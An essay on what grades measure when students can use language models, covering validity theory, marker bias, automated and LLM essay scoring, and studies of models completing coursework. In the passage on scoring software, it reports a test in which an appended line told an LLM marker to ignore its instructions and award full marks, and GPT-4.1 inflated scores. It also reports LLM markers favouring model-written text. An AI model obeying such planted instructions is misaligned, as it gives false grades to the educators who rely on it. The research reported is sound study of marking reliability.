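# Fluent answers and real learning: what grades measure when students can use language models

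## What does a grade claim about a student?

Educational assessment means gathering evidence about what students know and can do, and drawing conclusions from it. Schools and universities gather much of this evidence in writing, as essays, problem sheets, reports and exam scripts. Teachers mark the work, and the marks add up to a grade. Admissions officers, employers and the bodies that license doctors and engineers then rely on the grade without having seen the work.

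The people who read a grade have little interest in the essay itself. They want to know what the student can do later, on other problems, and they read the grade as a claim about that. That inference has long rested on the assumption that a student must understand a subject to write well about it. Language models are systems that are trained on text and write answers, essays and code on request. ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, and Claude are products that run on them. The assumption no longer holds, because a student can now use such a product to hand in a polished and correct answer without having the knowledge it displays.

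### A paragraph about bonds

Suppose a tutor asks a finance student for a paragraph on why bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The student submits one saying that a bond is a promise of fixed payments, so when rates rise and newly issued bonds pay more, buyers will take the old bond only at a lower price. The paragraph is correct and clear, and it earns a high mark. A few days later the tutor asks in passing whether the price of a two-year bond or a thirty-year bond would fall further, and the student cannot answer.

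The answer follows from the mechanism in the paragraph. The price of a bond is the sum of its future payments, each discounted at the market interest rate:

P = C/(1+r) + C/(1+r)² + … + (C+F)/(1+r)ᵀ

Here C is the yearly payment, F the sum the borrower repays at the end, T the number of years and r the interest rate. The discount compounds, so a rise in r reduces the value of the most distant payments most. Two bonds that each pay 5 a year and repay 100 are both worth 100 when the rate is 5%. At 6%, the two-year bond is worth about 98.2 and the thirty-year bond about 86.2. The direction is clear without the arithmetic, because the holder of the long bond is stuck with the low payments for longer. To answer the tutor's question, the student only had to use what the paragraph had already shown.

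### From one answer to a degree

The construct is the knowledge or skill that an assessor wants to measure, which here is an understanding of how interest rates move bond prices. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a mark. The term describes the conclusion, and applies only loosely to the test, because the same maths paper may be good evidence for placing a pupil in next year's class but poor evidence for judging the pupil's teacher.

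The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that assessors write out the inference as a series of steps and check each one. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (Shaw and Crisp, 2015) adapted this approach to written school examinations, after trials on international A levels in geography and physics. This version has five steps, which the bond paragraph can illustrate.

| Step | What has to be true | In the bond case |
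|---|---|---|
| From task to performance | The task draws out the knowledge that the assessor wants to measure | The student wrote the paragraph out of an understanding of bonds |
| From performance to score | The mark reflects the quality of the performance | Clear, correct explanations get high marks |
| From score to syllabus | The student would do about as well on other tasks from the syllabus | The student could compare a long bond with a short one |
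| From syllabus to wider subject | The competence carries over to the subject beyond the syllabus | The student could see what a rate rise does to a pension fund |
| From competence to decision | People use the grade for purposes it can support | A university awards a finance degree, and a bank hires its holder |

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, condenses the chain to four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications) and advises assessors to concentrate their evidence on the most questionable assumption. For work that students do at home, the most questionable assumption is now the one in the top row of the table. In an exam hall, an invigilator gives good grounds for believing that the candidate produced the script. Shaw and Crisp left that step unchanged when they revised their framework because no problems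 had come up with it. This was reasonable for traditional exams in 2015.

A failure at that step is hard to detect at later steps. The marker of the bond paragraph gave the text the mark it deserved, but the error had occurred before marking began and carried through every later step. Steps below the top row can fail too. *When Students Use AI*, a preprint on assessment design, distinguishes ten threats to validity across the whole chain, from the definition of the subject to the use of the grade. It proposes a checklist to help assessors find the weak step, but the checklist includes no measurements of how often each step fails.

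### Why anyone trusted the essay

Written answers have practical advantages. Three hundred students can answer the same question in the same week. The answers stay on file, so a second marker can check the first marker's grade and a student can appeal. Essays also give students room to show their reasoning, unlike tick-box questions.

Before language models, the easiest way for most students to produce a good explanation of bond prices was to learn something about bond prices. Some copied, leaned on a parent, or paid a ghostwriter, but most students do not buy their assignments, as Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validity matters more than cheating*.

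With a language model, a student can produce an explanation of bond pricing with little effort and without knowing what a bond is. Developers train the model to predict how text continues, using a large body of writing that includes many textbook accounts of bond pricing, and then tune it to follow instructions. The student pastes in the tutor's question, and the model writes an explanation in seconds. If the student asks, it will shorten the explanation or make it sound like a first-year's work. The model could just as readily answer the question about the two-year and thirty-year bonds, even though the student could not.

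Crawford, Fitzgerald and Taylor (2026), in *The Essay and Multiple-choice Questionnaires Are Not Dead, But No Longer Enough*, argue that generative AI did not cause a crisis of validity but exposed the limits of judging learning from submitted work. That seems half right. A good essay never guaranteed that the student understood the subject. But for most students it was a sound basis for inferring understanding, because submitting someone else's work took money, nerve or a friend's help. It is much weaker evidence now that a student can get an essay by opening another browser tab.

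### Two faults in a mark

Samuel Messick, whose account of validity dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, described two general faults in assessments. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in marks that comes from something other than the knowledge or skill being assessed. A maths test full of long word problems has this fault because slow readers lose marks for their reading. Construct under-representation means the assessment covers too little of that knowledge or skill, as when a reading test uses only one kind of passage.

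Help from a model produces irrelevant variance of an awkward sort, because it repeats. Write a student's mark as X = C + S + E, where C is the part due to the construct, S is a steady boost or handicap from something else, and E is random error. If the three are independent and a department averages n essays, the variance of the average across students is

Var(C) + Var(S) + Var(E)/n

More essays shrink the error. They leave S untouched, provided that each student gets the same help every time. A department that replaces two take-home essays with ten will therefore get more consistent marks, and part of what the marks consistently record may be who uses a model and how well. (Markers who warm to good prose add to S too, with or without a model.)

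The bond assignment has both faults, and fixing one leaves the other. The prompt under-represents the construct, since a student can answer it with a single stock explanation without applying it. If the tutor adds the question about maturities but still lets students answer at home, the coverage improves, but students can have a model answer both parts. If the tutor keeps the old prompt and moves it into a supervised room, students can't use a model, but one who has memorized the explanation still passes.

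Messick also warned against reading too much into failure. A report that a child did not perform a task may be accurate, but somebody has to rule out poor motivation, inattention or deafness before concluding that the child is unable to perform it. Likewise, when a student submits a correct explanation, somebody has to rule out other sources for it before concluding that the student can explain the idea. A student who goes blank at the tutor's question may be nervous, so one stumble is weak evidence, and a few more questions would help.

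### Campbell's law

Grades are subject to pressure as well as error. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. This is now called Campbell's law.

One of Campbell's cases was a school experiment in Texarkana, in which outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each child's gains on an achievement test, and they were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the aim. By Campbell's own account, the evidence for Campbell's law was mostly anecdotal. The law generalises from cases that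 also include police clearance rates and Soviet production targets, and it includes no figure for how many people will game a measure at a given level of stakes.

Essay marks fit the pattern. They help to decide who passes the year, who wins a scholarship and who gets an interview, and they reward the text a student submits. A student under pressure therefore has a reason to improve the text in the easiest way, which now often means doing so without learning the subject. Both halves of the law apply. The mark stops tracking understanding, and the essay, which the tutor set so that students would struggle with the material, becomes a document to obtain. Lower stakes should reduce both effects, though a tired student may still want to finish quickly when no scholarship depends on the mark.

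### Cheating or bad evidence?

Most of the argument about students and language models has been about cheating. Dawson and colleagues, assessment researchers at Australian universities, think cheating gets too much attention. Times Higher Education's *AI* (2025) reported that Phillip Dawson made the case again at a conference of the UK's Quality Assurance Agency, complaining that cheating and AI had taken over the debate on assessment.

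Dawson and colleagues start by asking why cheating is wrong. Following the philosopher Mathieu Bouville, they object that calling it unfair to other students treats education as a race. Where teachers mark everyone against a fixed standard, one student's unearned grade does not lower anybody else's, although incompetent graduates may devalue the degree for all. Harm to the cheat's own learning is not a sufficient reason either, since part-time jobs and hobbies also harm learning and nobody disciplines students for those. The remaining reason is that cheating damages validity, because students pass without having shown what the pass certifies. If that is the problem, cheating is only one of several threats to validity. Another is an exam that prevents a disabled student from showing real ability.

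A submission that gives no sound evidence of ability should get no credit, but withholding credit is not a judgment of the student's character. Measures against cheating are justified only if they improve the evidence of ability. Remote proctoring, in which software watches candidates at home, may deter copying but may also shut out capable students. Software that detects AI writing may catch some students who use AI but leave markers falsely confident about the rest. An essay written under an unenforceable ban on AI is a poor basis for a high-stakes grade. These conclusions assume that markers grade against a standard. Where grades rank students against each other, one student's inflated mark pushes another down, so the complaint about unfairness applies again.

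Defenders of academic integrity reply that honesty matters in its own right. A student who passes off someone else's paragraph has deceived the tutor, even if the grade is still accurate. Makridis and Englander, whom Dawson and colleagues cite for the opposing view, find fallacies in arguments that cheating is morally acceptable and put the burden of proof on those who make them. Bertram Gallant and Rettinger (2026), in *Going forward with integrity, staying human*, apply the point to outsourcing, which means having someone or something else do the work an exercise was meant to make the student do. They see the same failure of integrity whether the text comes from a friend, a paid writer or a model, because students misrepresent their knowledge and also miss out on learning.

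Honesty and validity are separate concerns. A student who knows bonds thoroughly but is short of time might submit a model's paragraph as original work. The grade happens to be right, even though the student lied. Another student might use a model exactly as the course rules allow, understand nothing and get a high mark. That grade is wrong, but nobody has lied. For the first case, Dawson and colleagues argue that universities that want honest graduates can make ethical conduct an explicit outcome and assess it, and that a student who avoids cheating only for fear of discovery has not shown integrity either. Their argument is fair, but it understates how much any unsupervised work depends on the student's word. For the narrower question of what a grade can support, validity is the better guide because it also covers the second case.

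### Learning and performance

The comparison with hobbies shows that lost learning is a weak reason to punish a student, but the loss may still be serious, because learning is the purpose of a course.

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that carry over to new settings, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The review collects experiments in which performance did not reflect learning. In a study from 1930, Tolman and Honzik let one group of rats wander a maze for ten days without reward, and these rats made as many errors as rats that were never rewarded. When food appeared in the goal box on the eleventh day, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, which showed that they had been learning the maze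 even though their earlier performance gave no sign of it.

Performance can also improve without much lasting learning, and this matters more for teaching. Practising the same thing over and over usually improves performance during the session, but spreading practice out usually helps people retain more. Baddeley and Longman found that British postal workers learned the keystrokes for typing new postcodes more effectively when their practice was more spread out. In some experiments, the conditions that produced the most errors during practice also produced the most learning.

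This research shows that good work during practice is an unreliable sign of learning, even when the work is entirely the student's own. It concerns motor skills and verbal material and predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how language models affect students. A paragraph written by a model is even weaker evidence of learning, since the student may have done none of the work. MIT Open Learning's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI*, a short explainer, observes that tasks which once counted as markers of learning now take a few keystrokes. Students can misjudge the result as easily as tutors can, because a clear explanation is easy to mistake for one's own understanding. Unaided performance, meaning what a student can do without a model or other outside help, is closer to what most people take a grade to mean, and unaided performance some weeks later is better evidence of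 learning.

### The false certificate and the lost learning

The bond paragraph did two kinds of harm. The first is a false certificate, a grade that certifies ability the student lacks. The mark went towards a degree, which a bank may one day take as a sign that its new analyst understands what a rate rise does to a portfolio. This hurts whoever relies on the grade, and classmates whose degrees come to count for less. The second harm is lost learning. The student skipped the half-hour of working out why fixed payments lose value, which was the point of the exercise. That loss falls mainly on the student, whether or not anybody graded the paragraph.

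An inaccurate grade and lost learning can each occur without the other. A student who does every exercise unaided, still finds the subject hard, and uses a model only for the final graded essay loses little practice but gets a grade that is too high. Another student has a model do every ungraded problem sheet, then fails a supervised exam. That grade is accurate, but the student has missed a term's learning. Supervision kept the bank from being misled about the second student, but it could have helped the student only if the prospect of the exam had prompted some practice beforehand.

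## Do markers reward good writing more than understanding?

The bond paragraph was both well written and correct, so its high mark could be due to either. Researchers can separate the two by keeping an answer's content the same, changing the writing, and checking whether the mark changes. They were doing this long before language models existed, and usually found that the mark changed.

### One essay, two versions

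In 1927, James asked teachers to score four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in neat handwriting and two in poor handwriting. Two months later, the teachers scored the same compositions with the neat and poor handwriting swapped. Legibility made a difference of about nine points. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reviews this experiment and many like it. It also cites a 1929 list of possible reactions to a messy script, in which a marker might give up partway and mark it low, award whatever the student seems to deserve without reading it, or read to the end in a worse mood.

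Poor handwriting might fairly count against a composition, but it should not count against a history answer. In 1966, Scannell and Marshall tested whether other writing flaws affect history marks by planting spelling, punctuation and grammar errors in a history essay. They told markers to judge only the content, but versions with more errors still tended to get lower marks.

Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, ran a more detailed version with 51 trainee English teachers. They made two versions of each of four essays by pupils learning English, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. Each trainee marked two essays with few errors and two with many, using seven four-level scales. Only one scale concerned spelling. The effect size d in the table is the gap between two averages in standard deviations (SD), a measure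 of how spread out scores are.

| Scale | Few errors | Many errors | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 1.10 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.86 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.32 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.29 (not significant) |

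Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the judgment of another. It was weaker for arguments than for vocabulary or grammar. When the trainees rated supporting arguments, strong essays scored 1.43 SD higher than weak ones, more than four times the effect of spelling. Still, some of these markers would tell a pupil with sound arguments and bad spelling that the arguments needed work.

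In a second experiment, some of the 66 trainees first read a one-sentence warning that spelling errors sway teachers. The warning reduced the halo effect on three of the six scales that spelling should not affect, and almost removed it for support of arguments (2.72 against 2.65). But these trainees had only four essays to mark, and the warning may wear off when a teacher has eighty.

In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two essays on economic globalisation to test good prose against good content. One read well but stayed general and did not fully address any part of the question. The other answered every part but contained 20 deliberate errors of language and structure. Separate groups of university students marked each essay, first without a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) and then with one that gave only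 10 of its 100 points to writing mechanics.

With the rubric, education students, most of them fairly new teachers, gave the polished essay 68.0 on average and the complete one 58.5. The gap had been smaller without the rubric (79.6 against 72.8), so the rubric did not help. Business students using the rubric scored the two almost equally, at 58.4 and 59.2. Rezaei and Lovorn had expected the education students to do better because they had studied assessment. There was only one essay of each kind, and different people marked each, so some of the gap may reflect a harsher group of markers.

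Detailed criteria may separate the qualities of an essay less well than they appear to. A review of the rubrics for Australia's national writing tests (NAP, 2020) found that markers' scores on supposedly distinct criteria followed common patterns, most likely because an overall impression influenced several scores at once.

Length is a harder case, because a longer essay may contain more. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays that pupils in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes. The pupils' English proficiency and background factors explained 38% of the variance in trained raters' scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. The raters may have overvalued length, or the longer essays may have been better in ways that the proficiency measures missed.

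Fleckenstein and colleagues then gave 84 trainee teachers a set of essays in which length had no relation to the trained raters' scores. The trainees gave the short essays higher scores, 3.11 against 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, and were hardest on essays that were both long and weak. They may have been penalizing padding, or the trained raters may have scored the long essays too high. The experiment cannot settle this because it used the trained raters' scores as the standard.

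### Software that counted words

Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s. The early systems were consistent but captured mainly surface features, as Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. Developers typically collected essays that people had already marked, had a program measure whatever it could count, and fitted a formula that predicted the human marks. A very simple one needs only the number of words, W:

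score = a + bW + cW²

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with just these terms explained 53% of the variance in human ratings. They also cite evidence that e-rater, scoring software from the American testing company ETS, gave length even more weight than human raters did. A formula fitted to human marks will reproduce the markers' habits, and if it contains only surface features, it cannot measure whether an essay is true.

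In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with a group of students to build BABEL, a program that took up to three keywords and generated a meaningless essay with grammatical sentences and impressive vocabulary. Commercial scoring software gave its essays high marks.

That software belongs to an earlier generation. A language model would easily recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense, but it has other weaknesses. Karjus and colleagues added a line to the end of each of 100 school essays, telling the marker to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then scored the essays an average of 6.43 points higher, out of 27. A human checking the scripts would probably notice the added line, and developers are working on defences.

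### Language models as markers

A language model can recognise that "nobody wants the old bond unless it's cheaper" is a sound explanation, which a word count never could. It may still give that sentence fewer marks than a polished one. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations in physics*, tested this on 116 short answers by Year 9 pupils in Hamburg. The pupils had to explain why two astronauts whose radio has failed cannot hear each other shout, but can faintly hear each other once they press their helmets together. (Sound cannot cross empty space, but it can travel through the helmets.)

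A trained expert had rated each answer's physics from 0 to 2 and its language from 0 to 4, ignoring each when rating the other. The language rating covered vocabulary and sentence structure but not spelling or punctuation. A second expert independently rated about a third of the answers, and the two agreed closely on both scales. Feser and Tschisgale then had eleven automated approaches score the physics. Nine were classifiers they had trained on the expert's scores, and the other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which used the expert's scoring scheme.

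The eleven approaches matched the expert on 67% to 78% of scores. Among answers with the same physics rating, all eleven were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker, though the link was statistically significant in five. Each step down the language scale multiplied the odds of a score that was too low rather than correct by between 1.3 and 3.9, depending on the approach.

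Good language, on the other hand, seldom earned physics marks that the expert had withheld. Only two approaches showed that pattern, and neither was a GPT-type language model. GPT-4.1 scored too low 23.0% of the time and too high 4.5%. The main fault was failing to find the physics in clumsy sentences. A pupil who understands the physics of sound but writes badly might therefore get a more accurate mark after a model tidies the prose, although the same model could also supply the physics.

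These results come from one question in one language. Nobody interviewed the pupils, so the expert also had to infer understanding from the written answer. Unlike Jansen and colleagues, Feser and Tschisgale did not change the writing themselves.

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammatical errors, in slang, and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two open models marked everything out of 10 and were explicitly told to ignore style. The table shows how many points each model took off the essays.

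| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Maths and programming answers lost few or no marks, presumably because the models could check whether the answers were correct. LLaMA's penalty for informality hardly varied from one essay to the next, so averaging over more essays would not remove it. An argument may lose some precision when someone rewrites it in slang, in which case part of the penalty was fair.

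Other results are mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study in which language models gave linguistic features more weight than human markers did, and another that found no difference in scoring accuracy between native and non-native writers.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions. Hardy measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. Agreement was lower on reading questions, where the marker has to interpret meaning, than on science questions, where matching facts helps more. It was also lower for GPT-type models, which learn by predicting the next word, than for models that process an answer in both directions. Questions that human markers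 found easy to score consistently were not reliably easier for models.

Hardy's explanation is that training on next-word prediction favours fluent surface patterns over meaning. The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because reading and science questions also differ in other ways. Hardy also warns that only the direction of the effects is trustworthy, not their size.

The most favourable evidence comes from Estonia, where Karjus and colleagues had models mark 1,545 essays from trials of the national school-leaving exams. The rubric has nine criteria worth up to three points each. Four cover content and structure, two cover vocabulary and syntax, and three cover spelling, punctuation and formatting. On the Year 9 essays, the best models gave totals within the range of the two human markers about two-thirds of the time. The Year 12 essays were harder to mark. GPT-4.1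 scored them 4.68 points too high on average, and a stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.27.

Human marking was not fully reliable either. In the 2024 exam for final-year pupils, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals raised the score. Karjus and colleagues conclude that models can help mark such exams if people make the final decisions, which European law requires anyway.

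GPT-4.1 also wrote 20 essays for the Year 12 exam, using the task, two source texts and guidance drawn from the rubric. Nineteen got full marks and the other lost one point for spelling. Among the pupils' 764 essays, one human marker gave full marks seven times and the other twice. But GPT-4.1 marked its own essays, and it also gave the pupils higher marks than people did, averaging 18.2 against 13.95. The fair comparison is therefore between GPT-4.1's average mark for its own essays, 26.95, and its average for the pupils' essays, 18.2. That is still a wide gap, though no human marked the machine's essays.

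All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well mark better, but they need to be tested with the same study designs, because a model can agree closely with human markers and still mark down clumsy prose.

### Do markers prefer a model's essay?

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 Korean essays, six by pupils and 24 by four models. The models averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the pupils 53.4. Two of the sixteen criteria, correct spelling and appropriate register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Pupils did better on creative content and natural phrasing, although the raters often disagreed about those. The models' lead was 24.8 points over elementary-school essays but only 8.6 over high-school ones.

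These figures include only two pupils' essays at each school level, so they do little more than illustrate how a rubric's scores can add up in a model's favour. The readers had also helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the author of each new essay while scoring it. Park and Han cite a much larger 2023 study in which teachers rated essays by ChatGPT above those of non-native students writing in English.

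A better essay can earn a higher score without favouritism, so researchers would have to match the essays for quality to show a preference. Neither of these comparisons did so. Markers' expectations may also change. Graham and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which markers gave handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt but expected typed ones to be free of slips. If most students now hand in flawless prose, markers may stop rewarding it and mark other students more harshly.

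For models as markers, there is more reason to suspect a real preference. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites one study in which automated scorers built on language models favoured GPT-generated text over human writing, and another in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to more predictable text. Predictable here means that a model finds each next word easy to guess, as it tends to with text that models write. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a similar pattern for feedback on student work. Models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower. A university that lets a model mark essays may therefore be giving an advantage to students who had a model write them. (Whether human markers can recognise such essays is a separate problem.)

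### The bond answer, line by line

A rubric should limit these effects by tying points to specific qualities. The rubric Rezaei and Lovorn used is typical, and with a small change it can be applied to three imagined answers to the question about bond prices.

The first is smooth and empty: "Interest rates and bond prices are closely linked. When rates change, investors reassess their holdings and the market adjusts, which makes this relationship central to portfolio management." It does not even say which way prices move. The second is clumsy and right: "Bond pay same money always. Rates go up, new bond pay more, so nobody want old one unless cheaper. Long bond drop more because you stuck longer." A model wrote the third after the student had pasted in the question and the rubric. A strict marker might award these points:

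| Criterion | Points available | Smooth but empty | Clumsy but right | Model with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Understanding of the argument | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Grasp of the implications | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Sources | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Writing mechanics | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 60 | 100 |

Organisation and mechanics are worth 35 points in this rubric, so an essay with nothing but fluency would fail in most places. The education students in Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment nevertheless gave the polished essay an average of 68. At least 33 of those points must have come from the lines for understanding and sources, although the essay cited no sources and did not fully answer the question. The complete essay averaged 58.5. Even with no points for organisation or mechanics, it could have earned up to 65, so it lost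 at least 6.5 points on lines unrelated to its errors.

The finance tutor could cut organisation and mechanics from the rubric and give those 35 points to a new line for applying the mechanism to a bond the student has not seen. The smooth answer would then score close to zero, and the clumsy one would beat it even if the marker favoured good prose. This would make the marking fairer and remove one reason for weak writers to turn to a model, but the third answer would still get full marks.

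### When the writing is the point

Examiners sometimes want to measure the quality of the prose. TESOL's *Writing Rating Scale*, made for language teaching, lists "fluent expression" among its criteria, and a language test that ignored vocabulary and grammar would miss part of what it is meant to measure. Length can also be legitimate evidence. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that in a timed foreign-language test, writing more may show that the writer finds it easier, whereas an e-mail should be short. The Estonian exam tests pupils' command of their own language, so giving points for spelling and style is reasonable.

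The boundary is less clear in other subjects, because part of knowing a subject is using its words correctly. A student who writes that a bond's yield falls when its price falls has made a mistake in finance, since the yield rises, and a marker who excused it as loose wording would be too lenient. A finance department may also want graduates who can explain a loss to a client. It can give that skill its own line in the rubric, and preferably its own mark, so that an employer can tell a weak writer from a weak analyst.

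Marks for prose are valid only if the student wrote it. A student who has a model correct the grammar in a finance assignment may still have done all the finance work, but in a writing exam the same correction replaces part of the skill the examiner meant to measure.

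## What does an unsupervised answer still prove?

The bond answer that a model wrote from the rubric earned full marks, but a short paragraph on a textbook topic is an easy test for a model. How much a tutor can conclude from other work done at home depends on how much of it a model can do equally well and whether anyone can tell when a model did it.

### What models can hand in

In August 2026 a committee of faculty, students and staff at MIT (2026) concluded that AI gives credible answers to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and code. The committee did not quantify this, but lecturers find much the same in their own courses. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) reports that AI can credibly answer most assignments in an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell.

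*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon University on building software around machine learning. Around 2021, GPT-3 wrote convincing answers to the course's reading quizzes without having seen the assigned paper. Five years later, AI agents (models that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks) could do every assignment. Kästner stopped treating written reflections as evidence of understanding, because a description of a good answer that is clear enough to guide a student will also guide a model. The same problem applies to most coursework.

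Some lecturers have tried to design homework that students cannot simply give to a language model. In *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026) built three introductory quantum programming assignments for this purpose. The values in each assignment depended on an identifier, so that students could not share answers. Students had to run their circuits in a simulator, submit the results in a fixed format and write short reflections. A program then compared the results with a hidden reference.

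Kaltchenko and Tiwana then imagined a student who makes as little effort as possible, giving ChatGPT the assignment, running the code it writes, pasting back any error message and submitting the result. They tried one version of each assignment 50 times, in separate sessions, and all 150 submissions passed. The different values had changed the numbers in the problem but not the reasoning, and the instructions contained everything ChatGPT needed to work out the answer. In earlier trials they had used real quantum computers, whose noisy output nobody can predict exactly, but ChatGPT could still write the code and interpret the output afterwards.

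The 150 out of 150 result covers only three beginners' assignments, and the grader checked only that the reflections were present or long enough, so the trials did not measure their quality. Still, teachers had hardened these assignments. A participant in the workshop behind *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) went further and said that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible.

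In Kaltchenko and Tiwana's trials, a person still had to paste in the assignment and run the code. An agent can do both. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relays reports from California community college teachers that agents log in to Canvas, an online course platform, and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments. Early in 2026 an entrepreneur launched Einstein, an agent for Canvas. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report that such agents can complete entire online courses.

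Models are still weaker on some kinds of questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 433 electrical and computer engineering questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 79–80% right, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 71–72%, and all four did much worse when a question included a figure. These questions are for prospective doctoral students, and newer models have since replaced all four. Laboratory work and live performance are harder to hand to a model, and the MIT committee expects they may need little adjustment.

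### Two earlier tests

In the summer of 2023, markers at the University of Reading unknowingly graded 63 psychology exam scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) had submitted the scripts for take-home exams in five modules through 33 fake student accounts, as they report in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They gave GPT-4 each question with a line about length and references, and submitted its answers almost unedited.

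Markers flagged some concern about poor practice in four of the 63 scripts (6%), and mentioned AI in only two of those. The model's grades averaged just over five percentage points higher than the students', about half the width of a degree class such as an upper second. Only 16% of the students' scripts scored above the model's median grade in the same module.

The one exception was a final-year module, where the model's essays scored towards the bottom of the class. Scarfe and colleagues thought the model might have struggled with more abstract reasoning, but they were cautious about interpreting the result because they had submitted only three essays to that module. They also thought it very likely that some of the real students had used AI, in which case the model was being compared partly with AI-assisted work.

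Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, looked at whole degree programmes. They collected 5,579 questions from past exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways. The most common of the eight answers was right for 65.8% of the questions, and at least one was right for 85.1%.

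With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4's most common answers would have passed between 80% and 100% of the sampled core courses in each of nine programmes, excluding projects. GPT-4 did worst on mathematical derivations and on the questions that instructors rated hardest. It also marked the open-ended answers, and gave slightly higher marks than the people who checked a sample.

### What errors used to reveal

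In 2023, a student who knew nothing about the subject could score 65.8% by submitting the most common of the model's eight answers. A student who could recognise the right answer among the eight might have scored up to 85.1%. The 19-point gap gives a rough idea of how much a student's own knowledge could add, though part of it is luck, because most of the questions were multiple choice and eight attempts will often include the right option. Marks still reflected understanding to some extent even when every student had used a model, because students who understood the subject caught mistakes that others handed in.

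Markers could also look for errors. The warning signs in Reading's guidance included answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the module, and citations that did not support the claim. Some of the scripts that markers found suspicious cited works that did not seem to exist. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators*, invented citations have become less of a problem since developers connected models to web search. Crawford and colleagues write that markers can no longer rely on odd phrasing or uneven writing quality either.

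Kaltchenko and Tiwana kept full records of nine of their sessions. In all nine, ChatGPT's first set of answers was correct, and the only problems to fix were missing software packages. A student who understood quantum circuits would have had no answers to correct, and so would have submitted the same work as a student who knew nothing about them.

On tasks that models get wrong, unsupervised answers still separate students by how well they check for errors. A tutor could therefore set more questions with figures, but this would work only until models got better at reading them. The workshop report on computing assessment likewise warns that tasks may resist AI only for a limited time, and suggests that teachers set tasks that remain difficult when a model does part of the work.

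### How much a good essay is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is lost when a model can write the essay. It gives the probability that a student understands the subject (U) after the marker has seen a good essay (G):

P(U | G) = P(G | U) P(U) / [P(G | U) P(U) + P(G | not U) P(not U)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a class understand bond pricing, and 90% of those write a good essay. Before language models, perhaps 20% of the others also managed one, by copying or by memorising a stock explanation. Of 100 students, 54 would understand and write a good essay, and 8 would write one without understanding. A good essay therefore raises the chance that its author understands from 60% to 54/62, or 87%.

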